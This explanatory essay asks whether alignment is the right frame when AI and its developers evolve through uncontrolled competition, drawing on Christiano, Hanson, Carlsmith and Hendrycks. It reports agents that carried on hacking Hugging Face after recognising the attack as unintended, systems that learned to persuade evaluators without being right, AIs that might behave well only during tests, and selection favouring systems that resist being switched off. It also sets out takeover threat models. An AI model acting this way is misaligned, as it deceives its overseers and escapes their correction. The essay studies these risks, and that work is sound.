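# Is alignment the right way to frame the AI problem if AI and its developers evolve beyond human control?

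## What the alignment problem asks and what the objection says it leaves out

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems do what the people in charge of them want. This is difficult because developers train a system such as a chatbot on large amounts of data and reward some outputs over others, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot fully predict or control the resulting behaviour. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right, without making the answers right more often.

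Failures of this kind matter more as AI systems do more. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a recent case in which AI agents run by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, called it a "misalignment incident". The agents had identified the attack as unintended but carried on, and one gave as a reason that its peers were doing it.

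The evolution objection is that even solving all of this would leave open where AI and the companies that build it end up after many generations, because nobody plans or controls that. How strong this objection is depends on what "alignment" means, and people use the word for quite different things.

### What "aligned" means

The narrowest definition in wide use comes from Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. (The operator is more generally called the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf the system acts.) He compares the AI to a human assistant who is doing their best. If the assistant buys you apples because they think you like them, but you prefer oranges, they have made a mistake but are still aligned with you. The definition concerns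 motives, not knowledge or ability. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, he gave it the more specific name "intent alignment".

Christiano's definition leaves out whether an assistant is well informed, how it affects other people, and what happens when many people use one. Suppose a resident asks an AI assistant to object to a block of flats planned for next door, and the assistant cites a by-law that the council repealed last year. The assistant is still aligned under this definition because it is trying to do what the resident wants. The families who would have lived in the flats want the opposite, but the definition ignores their wishes because the assistant doesn't work for them. Now suppose every resident of the city has such an assistant. Writing a decent objection used to take an evening, which kept the numbers down. The planning office now receives forty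 thousand objections, cannot read them all, and either gives up on public consultation or buys an AI system to read them. None of the residents wanted this, even though every assistant tried to do what its user wanted.

The example is invented, but the mechanism is plausible. As Großmann points out, many institutions rely on the fact that filing hundreds of comments or applications takes time and money, and AI removes that obstacle.

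Christiano left these things out of his narrow definition on purpose. He thought a broader definition was defensible but liked it less, because it would include many subproblems that he considered much less urgent and that probably need different techniques. He also called his own definition "extremely imprecise", since it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine and even less clear what it means for a person to want something. In a talk on how the pieces of alignment research fit together, he treated the whole field as one part of a broader project of making AI go well.

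Current definitions are mostly close to his but concern behaviour rather than motive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the working definition of much current research as "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", because scientists still do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have. By that standard, the repealed by-law probably does count as a failure of alignment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defines misalignment more widely, as any behaviour out of line with relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent. It lists "societal disruption", including inequality and shifts in a society's dominant values, as a separate kind of failure. But its examples of misalignment include actions taken for a user that have unintended bad consequences, so the flooded planning office might count as either.

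Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, sort definitions of alignment by asking what has to match what. Some researchers want a model's outputs to match its developer's intentions. Others want AI systems in actual use to stop creating or worsening harmful social trends. A group worried about catastrophe wants to be sure that very capable future systems do not pursue aims that would lead them to take over. These goals can conflict. Training a model to make fewer false statements helps against misinformation, but it also makes the model more competent, which is not obviously desirable to someone who fears a takeover.

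In its broadest use, "alignment" means that AI goes well for humanity. Christiano himself has used the word this way in *AI alignment topics*, notes for a funding programme that define alignment as building AI systems "which robustly advance human interests". Grietzer (2024), writing for the AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit research group, counts six different problems that people call "the Alignment Problem". One is making AI reasoning intelligible to people, and a broader one is ensuring that AI systems lead to good systemic and long-term outcomes.

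### The objection in steps

The evolution objection takes aim at the narrow sense. Set out in full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Alignment concerns particular AI systems and their principals.
2. The long-run outcome depends on successive generations of AI systems and of the organisations that develop them.
3. Competition and selection that nobody plans shape those generations. (Selection means that some variants get copied or kept more than others, so that the population changes over time.)
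4. Nobody can control that process.
5. So alignment is the wrong frame for the AI problem.

The idea is much older than computers. The novelist Samuel Butler put forward a version of it in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published in a Christchurch, New Zealand, newspaper on 13 June 1863 and reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). He predicted that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy" over the world and called for people to destroy every one of them. He added that if this was already impossible, human servitude had already begun.

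"Control" can mean two things in this argument. A principal controls a system if it can direct, correct or stop that system. A person or group controls the process if they can choose the direction of AI development as a whole and make that choice last. In the planning example, every resident controls an assistant, but nobody chose the flood of objections, and no resident could have stopped it by giving their own assistant different orders.

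If alignment is defined narrowly, it concerns particular systems by definition. This premise matters because Großmann claims that alignment does not compose, meaning that putting aligned parts together need not give an aligned whole. He cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues with organisations of AI agents, built from models whose developer had trained them to follow a written set of principles. The organisations reached business goals more effectively than single systems but scored worse on ethics. In another study, De Marzo and colleagues found that conformity could push a population of agents towards the opposite of the position that each agent held by default. Großmann admits that none of the studies he cites shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. The studies are therefore good evidence that today's safety training does not carry over from one agent to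 a group, but weaker evidence about what perfectly aligned agents would do.

Christiano's definition of alignment gives some support to the premise about successive generations. He says an aligned AI can still make mistakes, including building an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. So even on his definition, aligning one generation of systems does not guarantee that the systems they help build will be aligned.

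The claim that nobody plans the process is easily confused with the claim that nobody can control it. Nobody plans the price of bread in a market, yet governments have fixed it by law. While a description of the present is enough to show that AI development is unplanned, showing that it is uncontrollable requires an argument about what governments, companies or AI systems could do if they tried. The objection depends mostly on that argument.

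The last step also assumes that the right frame must address whatever determines the long-run outcome. Without that assumption, alignment could be the right frame even if nobody can control the process. Someone who thinks there will be no long run unless humanity survives the next twenty years can accept all four premises and still have good reason to work on alignment.

A careful version of the objection grants that somebody might build a superintelligence (an AI that outperforms humans at virtually every cognitive task) that does what its makers intended, and might even keep it aligned as it alters itself. It denies only that humans would stay in control of the larger system, which would include unaligned superintelligences as well as that one. It argues from general tendencies. Competition goes on nearly everywhere, and the stronger side tends to win. Intelligence counts for more than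 most kinds of strength, because an intelligent competitor can change what the competition is about. Weaker groups do sometimes manage stronger ones for long periods, but only through arrangements that some accident eventually breaks, after which the stronger group decides what happens to the weaker one.

The strength of this argument depends on the word "eventually". If an arrangement that keeps the stronger side in check has a constant one per cent chance of failing each year, it has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and practically none of lasting a thousand years. If the yearly risk starts at one per cent but halves every decade, the arrangement has roughly an 82 per cent chance of lasting for ever. The argument therefore needs a reason why the risk would not fall over time, and competition among ever more capable systems is the natural candidate.

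This version of the objection also concedes that humanity is not necessarily doomed, since people are in charge today and may be able to set starting conditions that do lasting good. That concession may weaken the objection more than it seems to, because whether the first very powerful systems are aligned looks like one of the more important starting conditions.

### Putting everything into the word

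People who use "alignment" broadly, to mean that AI goes well for humanity, can answer the objection quickly. They can say that a world that competition has ruined was never aligned, so alignment is not only about particular systems.

This works only as a matter of definition. It makes rivalry between developers, the design of institutions and the troubles of the planning office part of "the alignment problem" without bringing anyone closer to knowing what to do about them. Christiano's reason for keeping the definition narrow also applies here, because the techniques that stop a model from deceiving its user are unlikely to be the ones that stop two companies from racing each other.

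The broad sense also makes alignment very hard to check. Großmann imagines an AI that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. That AI was aligned by the standard of what anyone knew and intended then. If transformers go on to cause severe harm, a definition based on consequences would make it misaligned after the fact. He points out that the standard in negligence law is what people could have known when they acted, and he wants the same for alignment, with the target fixed before the system is tested against it. Otherwise "misalignment" risks becoming an explanation for anything that goes wrong.

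Grietzer's essay suggests why people move so easily between the narrow and the broad sense. He describes a picture that he calls the Berkeley Model, after a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, in which advanced AI agents either have learned what humans value or will try to take over or eliminate humanity. On this view, teaching AI agents human values is effectively enough to secure a good future, so it hardly matters whether "alignment" refers to the teaching or to the future. The evolution objection in effect denies that such teaching is enough. Using "alignment" for both makes this disagreement harder to see and doesn't settle it.

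### Not enough, no lasting difference, or the wrong focus

People who argue along these lines end up in different places, and the same writer will sometimes occupy two of them.

The mildest conclusion is that alignment is not enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues this in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. Even if developers solve alignment to the user and the developer, he expects people to voluntarily hand AI systems more and more power until the AIs control the future. Großmann makes the same kind of claim when he calls alignment "not sufficient". The claim is an objection to anyone who thinks solving alignment is all that safety requires. Großmann finds that attitude in a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence. In it, the institute demands a halt to AI development until somebody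 has solved the alignment problem. Christiano, for example, never said that alignment was enough, and many alignment researchers can accept that it isn't without changing anything they do.

The claim that alignment makes no lasting difference is much stronger. It requires later competition to remove whatever developers put into the early systems, so that worlds that start with aligned AI and worlds that start with misaligned AI end up in much the same state. This is hard to believe as a general claim, because a misaligned system could kill everyone, and that would be permanent. The claim is more plausible if it is limited to worlds in which humanity survives the early systems, where it depends on how strongly selection acts on AI systems and in which direction.

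Another complaint is that alignment directs attention to the wrong thing. Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, makes it for reasons that have little to do with evolution. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) imagines a member of a doomsday cult who wants help designing a virus. An aligned system may refuse, but other people will want systems without such limits, and removing the limits is cheap. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt's finding that a few hundred dollars of further training made an openly available model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Nielsen argues that the danger lies in the power that superintelligence confers, "regardless of the alignment of single systems", and that much alignment work makes things worse by speeding up progress towards that power.

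This charge does not follow from the fact that alignment is not enough. The flooded planning office, for example, does not show that AI assistants should disobey residents. To show that the focus is wrong, a critic has to compare alignment with other uses of the same money and attention. Großmann comes closest to making this comparison. He fears that waiting for a solution that may never come will delay work on making institutions more resilient, though he thinks alignment research has value and wants technical alignment alongside that work. Grietzer wants more attention for the market and political forces that shape AI, which he thinks talk of "alignment" tends to hide. But he also notes that advanced AI can inherit a corporation's profit motive only if it is at least minimally controllable. The future that worries him, in which companies and states use AI for their own ends, therefore requires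 AI that does roughly what it is told.

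## Whether humans have ever controlled such changes, and whether they should

The evolution objection depends on the premise that nobody can control how AI and its developers evolve. If nobody controlled any earlier change on this scale either, it is less obvious that AI threatens to take away anything humans had.

A veto is weaker than control of either a single system or the whole process, but the concept helps in comparing AI with those earlier changes. It is the power to stop one development, or keep it stopped, without choosing what happens instead. A town council that rejects every casino application has a veto over casinos, but it doesn't control what becomes of the town.

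### Farming and factories

Farming began in the Middle East more than ten thousand years ago, and later in several other places. Early farmers controlled their fields and herds fairly well, since they chose which seed to keep and which goats to breed. Each step probably made sense to them. Stored grain gets a family through a bad winter, and a settled family can raise more children than one that has to carry them. But more children needed more food, game near the village grew scarce, and after some generations the village could no longer have lived by hunting and gathering even if everyone had wanted to. Over the following millennia came epidemics, states, widespread slavery and stricter social ranks, which nobody had chosen. A band of foragers could refuse to farm, but it couldn't stop the farmers in the next valley, who soon outnumbered it.

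Industrialisation is a harder test, because by then there were governments that might have stopped it. Mill owners set out to make more cloth for less money, and they succeeded. They also helped create smoky, overcrowded cities full of infectious disease, which they had not intended and which the richer owners escaped by moving to the suburbs. The Luddites, English textile workers who began smashing machines in 1811, tried to stop the change, and Parliament responded by making machine-breaking punishable by death.

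Governments had more success for a while. In 1877 the Chinese government bought the country's first commercial railway, a short line near Shanghai that a British firm had built without permission, and tore it up. It rebuilt the line two decades later, after losing a war to Japan, which had industrialised faster. States could also change how industrialisation affected people, as Britain's Parliament did in 1833 when it restricted child labour in textile mills. But no state could choose whether the world would industrialise.

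### What there is to lose

Humanity has never controlled its long-run future, including the changes that farming and factories brought. It is therefore odd to describe the danger of AI as losing that control, as people who worry about AI often do. No generation can choose the long-run future while groups compete strongly or societies change at random. A few groups, such as the early Christians, have had a lasting influence, but they are exceptions.

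The phrase "beyond human control" may stand for several clearer worries. One is that even the most powerful people will have very little say over their own lives. Having that say doesn't require control over where civilisation is heading. Foragers twenty thousand years ago had no such control, but they could decide where to camp and whom to live with. Another worry is that people will end up in a world they dislike much more than people usually dislike theirs. A third is that humanity may be about to get a rare chance to control where civilisation is heading for the first time, by coordinating well enough to settle some things for good, and may miss it. Missing that chance would be bad only if the people who took it would have chosen something better than what happens by default.

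All of this could happen even if every AI system did roughly what its user wanted. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international authority. The plan failed because the American and Soviet governments could not agree on terms, and better engineering would not have changed that. Attempts to coordinate over AI could fail for similar reasons. Someone who thought that solving alignment was nearly enough to give humanity control of its future should therefore value alignment research somewhat less than before, and research on cooperation somewhat more.

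A good reply is that humanity could lose the potential to control its future without ever having had that control, just as a sixteen-year-old who has never voted loses something if the government abolishes elections. A stronger version is that AI will end up in control one way or another, so shaping the handover is humanity's only chance to control its future. This is less likely to be true than the claim that AI is one chance among several, because it is a stronger claim. But if it is true, so much depends on the handover that shaping it might deserve most of the effort anyway.

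On this view, alignment is more important because humans have never controlled their future. But the stronger reply depends on the assumption that succeeding at alignment gives someone control of the process, and according to the evolution objection, it does not.

How bad the outcome could be is a separate question from how much freedom people have to choose it. Human biology has probably kept human values within some range, and AI systems need not share that biology. The results of AI could therefore be much worse by our standards than the results of farming were by the standards of foragers. It doesn't follow that we have less choice about AI than foragers had about farming.

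### Hanson on drifting values

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks much of the fear of AI is really fear of the future. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that human values have changed enormously over history and that reasoning had only a modest influence on the changes. He expects the changes to speed up even without AI. Our human descendants would then hold very different values, grow more capable than their elders and displace them, possibly by force. He asks why we should worry more about AIs doing the same.

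Hanson thinks people are partial to their own kind, and that the line between humans and machines brings out this partiality more strongly than almost any other. He thinks this "othering" of AIs leads people to demand that AI systems be far more locked down and "brainwashed" (his gloss on "aligned") than they would ask most humans or organisations to be. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson (2023) attributes the attitude partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to fear of change. In *AI is Acceleration*, also on Overcoming Bias, he adds that descendants have regularly changed their priorities and won most conflicts with their ancestors, and that preventing AIs from doing so would require ancestors to gain "unprecedented powers over descendants". He still held this view in September 2026, when he published *Don't Other AIs*.

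*Tales from the Drift Wars*, by the game designer Frank Lantz, paraphrases at length one of the recorded conversations, between Hanson and the AI researcher Katja Grace. Grace suggests that some core values, such as enjoying one's experiences, have changed much less than others. Hanson replies that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do. He then asks how general the thing worth preserving is supposed to be. You might not mind losing a particular song as long as people still like hip hop, or losing hip hop as long as people still like music. You might even give up music if people still enjoyed something equally complex and skilful. Hanson sees no principled place to stop. Grace answers that you have a reason to preserve whatever you value.

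She also asks whether people could delay change to gain more control over future values. Hanson doubts this would make a difference in the long run and thinks it would be unfair to their descendants. He imagines people in 1960 deciding what all future computers could be like, which he thinks would have gone badly. He is more afraid that humanity will coordinate to prevent strange futures, never leave the solar system and slowly decay.

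Hanson's evidence for partiality is fairly weak. He observes that people who worry about AI also tend to expect AIs to have strange values, deceive people and be good at plotting with one another, and tend to place a lower moral value on AI experiences. He argues that these correlations would be puzzling unless partiality explained them. But a factual belief could produce most of the same pattern, since someone who has concluded that training produces alien minds will naturally also expect more deception and conflict. Hanson accepts that causation can run in both directions, so we can't tell from the correlations which explanation is right.

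His use of the word "descendants" is also a problem. A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias asks how people would feel if a single family from a different culture were going to be the ancestors of everyone on Earth. For almost everyone alive, AIs built by a few companies would be descendants in an even weaker sense than that family's offspring would.

Hanson has since come to see drift as a serious danger, though he now uses the word more narrowly, for cultural change that selection no longer corrects. In Nothing Human's interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution*, he calls cultural evolution literally Darwinian, because cultures inherit traits, vary, and differ in how well they spread. Selection used to weed out cultures that couldn't sustain themselves. On Overcoming Bias he lists what has changed. The environment now changes quickly, and activists push for cultural changes that have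 little to do with survival. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into one elite world culture. Cultures also hardly ever die now, because of health, wealth and peace.

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarises a 2024 talk in which Hanson said there would be "hell to pay" for cultural drift. In *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, a podcast interview with Daniel Faggella, he warned that the present world order is likely to collapse and that a more adaptive one will replace it.

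Hanson, then, also sees danger in uncontrolled change. He fears change with too little selection, whereas people who accept the evolution objection fear selection so strong that human values don't survive it. In *AI is Acceleration* he expects love, friendship, parenting and government to become adaptive again, probably as large capitalist organisations constrain them more. He thinks competition among AIs working for subsistence wages could bring this about sooner. Many who accept the objection would consider that outcome the disaster they fear.

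A line under a later post on Overcoming Bias expresses slightly more optimism about solving cultural drift, provided that roughly human-level AI arrives before our civilisation falls. Commenters on the post complain that "adaptive" can mean different things. A culture may spread by winning people over or by leading its members to have more children, and modern culture does well at the first and badly at the second. An AI might be adaptive just because it makes money for its owner. Whichever meaning Hanson intends, most possible solutions to drift offer humanity "little conscious collective control over its future", according to the summary of another Overcoming Bias post.

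### Steering and waiting

In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith grants Hanson, for the sake of argument, that even without AI, human values would drift until our descendants were as alien to us as a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Carlsmith says this would give anyone who cares about the future a reason to exert more control over it, and that drift being normal is no reason to accept it.

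Hanson likes to ask whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values for us. Carlsmith thinks this is a bad test, because almost any creature will be glad that the process that produced it didn't produce something with other values. If we accidentally created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad too. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection, that they didn't fix our values. Perhaps they would, because if someone could have convinced Aristotle that slavery was wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson can't easily give this answer, because he denies that reason had much to do with how values changed. His account seems to imply that the Greeks would be horrified by us even after thinking it over, and that we should still follow their example.

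Steering, in Carlsmith's sense, can leave room for moral progress that we would endorse after reflection, rather than fixing today's values permanently. He denies that it amounts to brainwashing. If a boulder is about to hit a button that creates one person, and you divert it to a button that creates someone with different values, you haven't brainwashed the first person. He admits that today's AI training looks less like this case, since it doesn't create a mind from scratch, and that it raises much more serious worries about brainwashing. He also shares some of Hanson's discomfort with controlling what future people value.

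Carlsmith is less impressed by Hanson's claim that AIs will be much like us. Hanson expects AIs to share many human values because companies will build them to fill human jobs, and he expects law and competition to keep the peace, as they do among people and firms now. Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from AIs fitting into the economy to their having values like ours, and takes for granted that laws protecting humans will still work when AIs have most of the hard power. Carlsmith seems right here. A court order binds a large company because somebody stronger than the company will enforce it. Wanting to keep power away from a neighbour who likes to murder people is also not prejudice, so some fear of others is reasonable.

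One part of Hanson's case is more convincing. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay points out that AIs need not unite against humans, just as clever people could perhaps defeat everyone else in a fight but have never thought of themselves as a side. This makes a planned takeover less likely, but it does little to answer the evolution objection, because competition can push people aside without anyone planning it.

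Even if steering is justified, people have a poor idea of what they would value in circumstances very unlike their own, which is a reason to wait. Waiting lets us work out which large changes in values are good before we allow any, an option we lose if we allow them now. Civilisation might last a billion years, so it seems hasty to give up on understanding the matter within the next ten. Waiting could turn into permanent stagnation, but a pause of a million years would still leave nearly all of that time.

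Hanson would object that people learn about many things by doing them. If people in 1960 had spent twenty years thinking about computers without building any, they probably wouldn't have learned much. But people who are waiting can still run experiments, as long as they can undo the results. The bigger difficulty is that waiting requires a veto that applies everywhere, because a company or country that waits on its own leaves the decision to those that don't.

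### Firms and governments in charge

Some critics on the political left think it is a mistake to say that "humanity" has lost control of AI, because this overlooks the particular people who are making the decisions. They draw on Marx and on the political theorist Langdon Winner, who wrote that "behind industrialization" one always finds "the industrialists". Even the pace of change is partly somebody's decision. Henry Ford, for instance, reorganised his factories to build cars faster.

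Governments steer AI by funding research under national strategies, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to hold back China. Saudi Arabia's crown prince has promoted Neom, a plan for new cities that run on AI and robotics, partly to strengthen his own position. In *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*, Myers West (2024) argues that a handful of firms control the computing infrastructure, data and labour that AI needs and have set its direction. *Beyond Control Will to Power in AI*, a book chapter, likewise argues that the danger is control by organisations whose motives may not match the public interest. If that is right, the remedy is to give citizens more say. In San Francisco in 2022, public protest stopped a plan to let police use robots that could kill.

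AI development is full of deliberate decisions, as the critics rightly say, but so was industrialisation, and no mill owner chose the industrial Britain that resulted. The people in charge control the process only if they can choose a different direction and make it last. The critics' own evidence suggests that many of them can't. They report that Chinese technology companies have to keep advancing AI because innovation is the only way to survive in a ruthless market. Such a company can choose which product to build next, but it can't stop innovating for long. American chip restrictions may slow China down, but they also give it a reason to build its own chips.

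The political critique is stronger as an argument about vetoes. If a few firms and governments direct most of the work, only a few parties would have to agree to stop something. A single company can already halt its own training runs, as some did in 2026, but a lasting veto would require its competitors to stop too.

### Technologies that people held back

Competition does not always defeat restraint, since some countries have given up a useful technology for decades. Hanson himself gives an example in his conversation with Grace, where he says the world could have ten times as much energy but chose not to pursue nuclear power. This is too sweeping, since France gets most of its electricity from reactors, but some countries did make that choice. Austria finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, then narrowly voted in a November 1978 referendum not to switch it on, and it has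 never run. The veto has lasted for decades, but several of Austria's neighbours built reactors anyway.

The ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, is a better test because it covered the whole world and cost companies money. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited production, and later amendments phased it out. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined, and a fund helped poorer countries switch to alternatives. Eventually every member of the United Nations joined, and CFC production fell almost to nothing.

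Some producers cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and others then traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down and emissions soon fell again, so the ban survived a serious violation. But the ban could only block certain chemicals, not determine what replaced them. Many manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which don't deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate, and in 2016 governments had to negotiate another agreement to reduce those.

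The ban on biological weapons went much worse. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and in 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a convention prohibiting such weapons, but it did not provide for inspections. Soon afterwards the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that secretly developed biological weapons on a huge scale. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned the extent of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

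It is therefore too strong to call technology uncontrollable in general, but the ban on CFCs had unusual advantages. Anyone with the right instruments could detect banned emissions in the air, and companies could sell substitutes that did nearly the same job. Biological weapons were easy to hide, and each side had reason to fear that the other was building them. AI has something in common with both. Large data centres are hard to conceal, but a more capable AI system has no obvious substitute, and governments expect military advantages from having one. A ban on AI development would probably be harder to maintain than the ban on CFCs, even if inspectors could find every data centre.

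## What selection is and whether it favours AI systems that resist people

Unless a ban holds back AI development, competition will strongly influence which AI systems spread. According to the evolution objection, the systems that spread will become harder and harder for people to direct. This prediction is based on a theory about living things, so whether it holds depends partly on how much of that theory applies to software.

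In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions under which a population evolves by natural selection. Its members differ (variation). Offspring resemble their parents (heredity). And some variants survive and reproduce more than others because of how they differ (differential reproduction). None of these conditions requires genes, so they can also apply to things like recipes, when people copy some versions more than others.

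What reproduces in the case of AI depends on what you count. A model's weights are the numbers that training has set, and a company reproduces them by running another copy. The copies are practically perfect, so variation has to come from people who train something new. A fine-tune is a model that somebody has trained a little further for their own purposes, and it keeps most of what its parent had learned. Prompts, the written instructions that steer a model's behaviour, spread when users paste and alter each other's, although the model underneath stays the same. A design such as the transformer can spread to a rival company that never sees the weights. A product line, such as OpenAI's series of GPT models, may share little from one model to the next except a training recipe and a brand. It reproduces by winning customers, who pay for a successor. (Selection may also act on the companies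 themselves, which is a separate matter.)

The choice of unit matters because a trait can outlast the thing that carried it. If a company deletes a charming model but trains the next one on the same users' ratings, the charm persists even though the original weights are gone.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes gradient descent as the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems. Gradient descent repeatedly makes small adjustments to a model's weights to improve its score on some objective. Strictly speaking, it doesn't meet Lewontin's conditions, since it alters one model rather than choosing among many. But developers do choose among objectives and training recipes, and they copy the ones that work.

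### The Price equation

A population can meet Lewontin's conditions whichever way selection pushes, and however weakly. To work out the direction and the strength, biologists use an equation that George Price published in 1970. For some trait z, let w be the number of copies that each member of the population leaves, and let Δz be how much the trait changes between a member and its copies. Then

change in mean z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

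Here Cov is the covariance, E is the average over the original population, and w̄ is the average number of copies. A member that leaves three copies counts three times in the next generation, so the new mean is E(w(z + Δz))/w̄. Subtracting the old mean gives the two terms above.

The selection term, Cov(w, z)/w̄, is positive if members with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative if they leave fewer. The transmission term, E(wΔz)/w̄, is the average change from parent to copy, with each parent weighted by the number of copies it leaves. In biology this change often comes from mutation. In AI it includes the effects of anything developers do to a model before releasing the next version.

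Suppose three equally common model lines score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for deference, meaning readiness to accept correction from the people in charge, on a scale with no maximum. Customers prefer models that do the job without asking, so the most deferential line leaves one copy, the middle one leaves two and the least deferential leaves three. Mean deference therefore falls from 0.6 to 0.5, and the selection term is −0.1. If developers then raise deference by 0.15 in every copy, the transmission term is +0.15 and the mean rises to 0.65, which is higher than the original 0.6 even though selection lowered it.

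This depends on every developer making the change. If the developer of the most popular line doesn't, the transmission term shrinks to 0.075 and mean deference falls to 0.575. A correction's effect is proportional to the number of copies it reaches, so the developers with the most customers matter most. They may also have the least reason to change.

However, selection reduces the variation it depends on. If these three lines kept leaving one, two and three copies, the least deferential line would soon make up nearly the whole population, and selection alone could never push the mean below 0.3. Developers who added 0.15 to every copy in every generation would easily outpace selection. Selection could keep pace only if someone kept producing models less deferential than the existing ones, perhaps while looking for a commercial edge.

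People disagree about which term dominates AI evolution, and also about whether the selection term is positive or negative. If customers liked deferential models best, and the three lines left three, two and one copies instead, selection alone would raise mean deference to 0.7.

### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, gave the best-known argument that selection will work against us. It appears in Hendrycks (2023), *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, and it goes roughly like this:

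1. AI systems vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and people copy some more than others, so natural selection acts on them.
2. Competition between companies and between countries largely determines which ones people copy.
3. Selection of this kind favours selfish systems.
4. So the most influential AI systems will be selfish, and human control over them will erode.

The first premise is easy to accept. Hendrycks expects AIs to vary because armies, banks and students want different things from them. Heredity requires only that new AIs resemble earlier ones, and developers reuse old data and designs even when they train a model from scratch. He concludes that only the intensity of selection is uncertain. But Lewontin's conditions also don't determine which traits selection will favour, so the rest of the argument has to show that.

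Hendrycks supports the claim about competition with the history of the field. Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Two decades later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Large language models then picked up abilities that nobody had planned. Each time, developers gave up some understanding in return for performance. This is good evidence that competition erodes safety properties that customers don't notice. It is weaker evidence about properties they do notice, since developers have also worked hard to make models follow instructions, which customers want. Hendrycks is also inconsistent in how confidently he states this premise. He writes in the paper that natural selection "may be a dominant force" in AI development, but his lecture slides with the same title open with the claim that it will dominate.

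He uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. An agent whose owner has told it not to get caught breaking the law has options that a strictly law-abiding agent lacks, so it will tend to do better in business. An AI that handles much of a company's daily work is awkward to switch off, so it tends to stay on. A system that only seems useful may spread as well as a useful one.

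Hendrycks doubts that the reasons animals help each other would lead AIs to help us. Vampire bats feed hungry members of their group, who may later return the favour, but humans might soon have nothing to offer a far more capable AI. Animals also help their relatives, but we are more closely related to cows than to any machine. Clever AIs might discover moral truths, but this would protect us only if such truths exist and are good for humans, and the AIs act on them.

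This argument uses the word "selfish" too broadly. Hendrycks counts an AI that automates a job as selfish towards the worker, even if it has no idea what a human is. That AI may be doing exactly what its principal wants. Displacing some people on the orders of others is very different from resisting everyone's orders. Hendrycks has good reasons to expect displacement, but competition is less likely to produce resistance, because owners will usually want to replace an agent that ignores instructions.

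Resistance can spread only if owners cannot see it or would lose too much by acting on it. Hendrycks offers reasons to expect both. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that cut emissions during tests and let them rise on the road, and an AI might behave well only during tests. Companies may also come to depend on an AI so heavily that they keep it after they stop trusting it. These reasons are plausible, but they show only how selection could favour resistance under certain conditions.

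He proposes many countermeasures and doesn't claim that any is enough. Some would change the AI systems. Developers could design better training objectives, perhaps including a simulated "moral parliament" in which delegates for different ethical views bargain over what the AI should do. They could add an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks immoral actions, and build tools for inspecting a model's inner workings. Other measures would change which systems succeed. Governments could regulate AI somewhat as they regulate aircraft, and a coalition of AIs and people, which he calls a "Leviathan", could restrain AIs that try to dominate. He also wants to withhold rights from AIs for several decades, avoid building AIs that can suffer, and have companies and countries cooperate to "extinguish competitive pressures".

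Much of this list is alignment research. Hendrycks rejects the idea that aligning an AI to one person is enough, but he recommends alignment work as one way to shape the population. In terms of the Price equation, alignment work increases the transmission term. Regulation and cooperation act mostly on the selection term, and he thinks people need to work on both terms.

### Cowen asks for a model

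In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, an April 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen asked why someone who reportedly put the chance of doom above 80 per cent had not built a formal model, when such models are common in biology and economics. He wanted any such model to assume that people will copy and recommend AIs that please them, at least early on, and he noted that few of us try to hire ruthless assistants. He also wanted it to assume that people can use principal-agent contracts, which reward somebody for results when you can't watch everything they do. If an AI shirks completely, people may stop investing in it.

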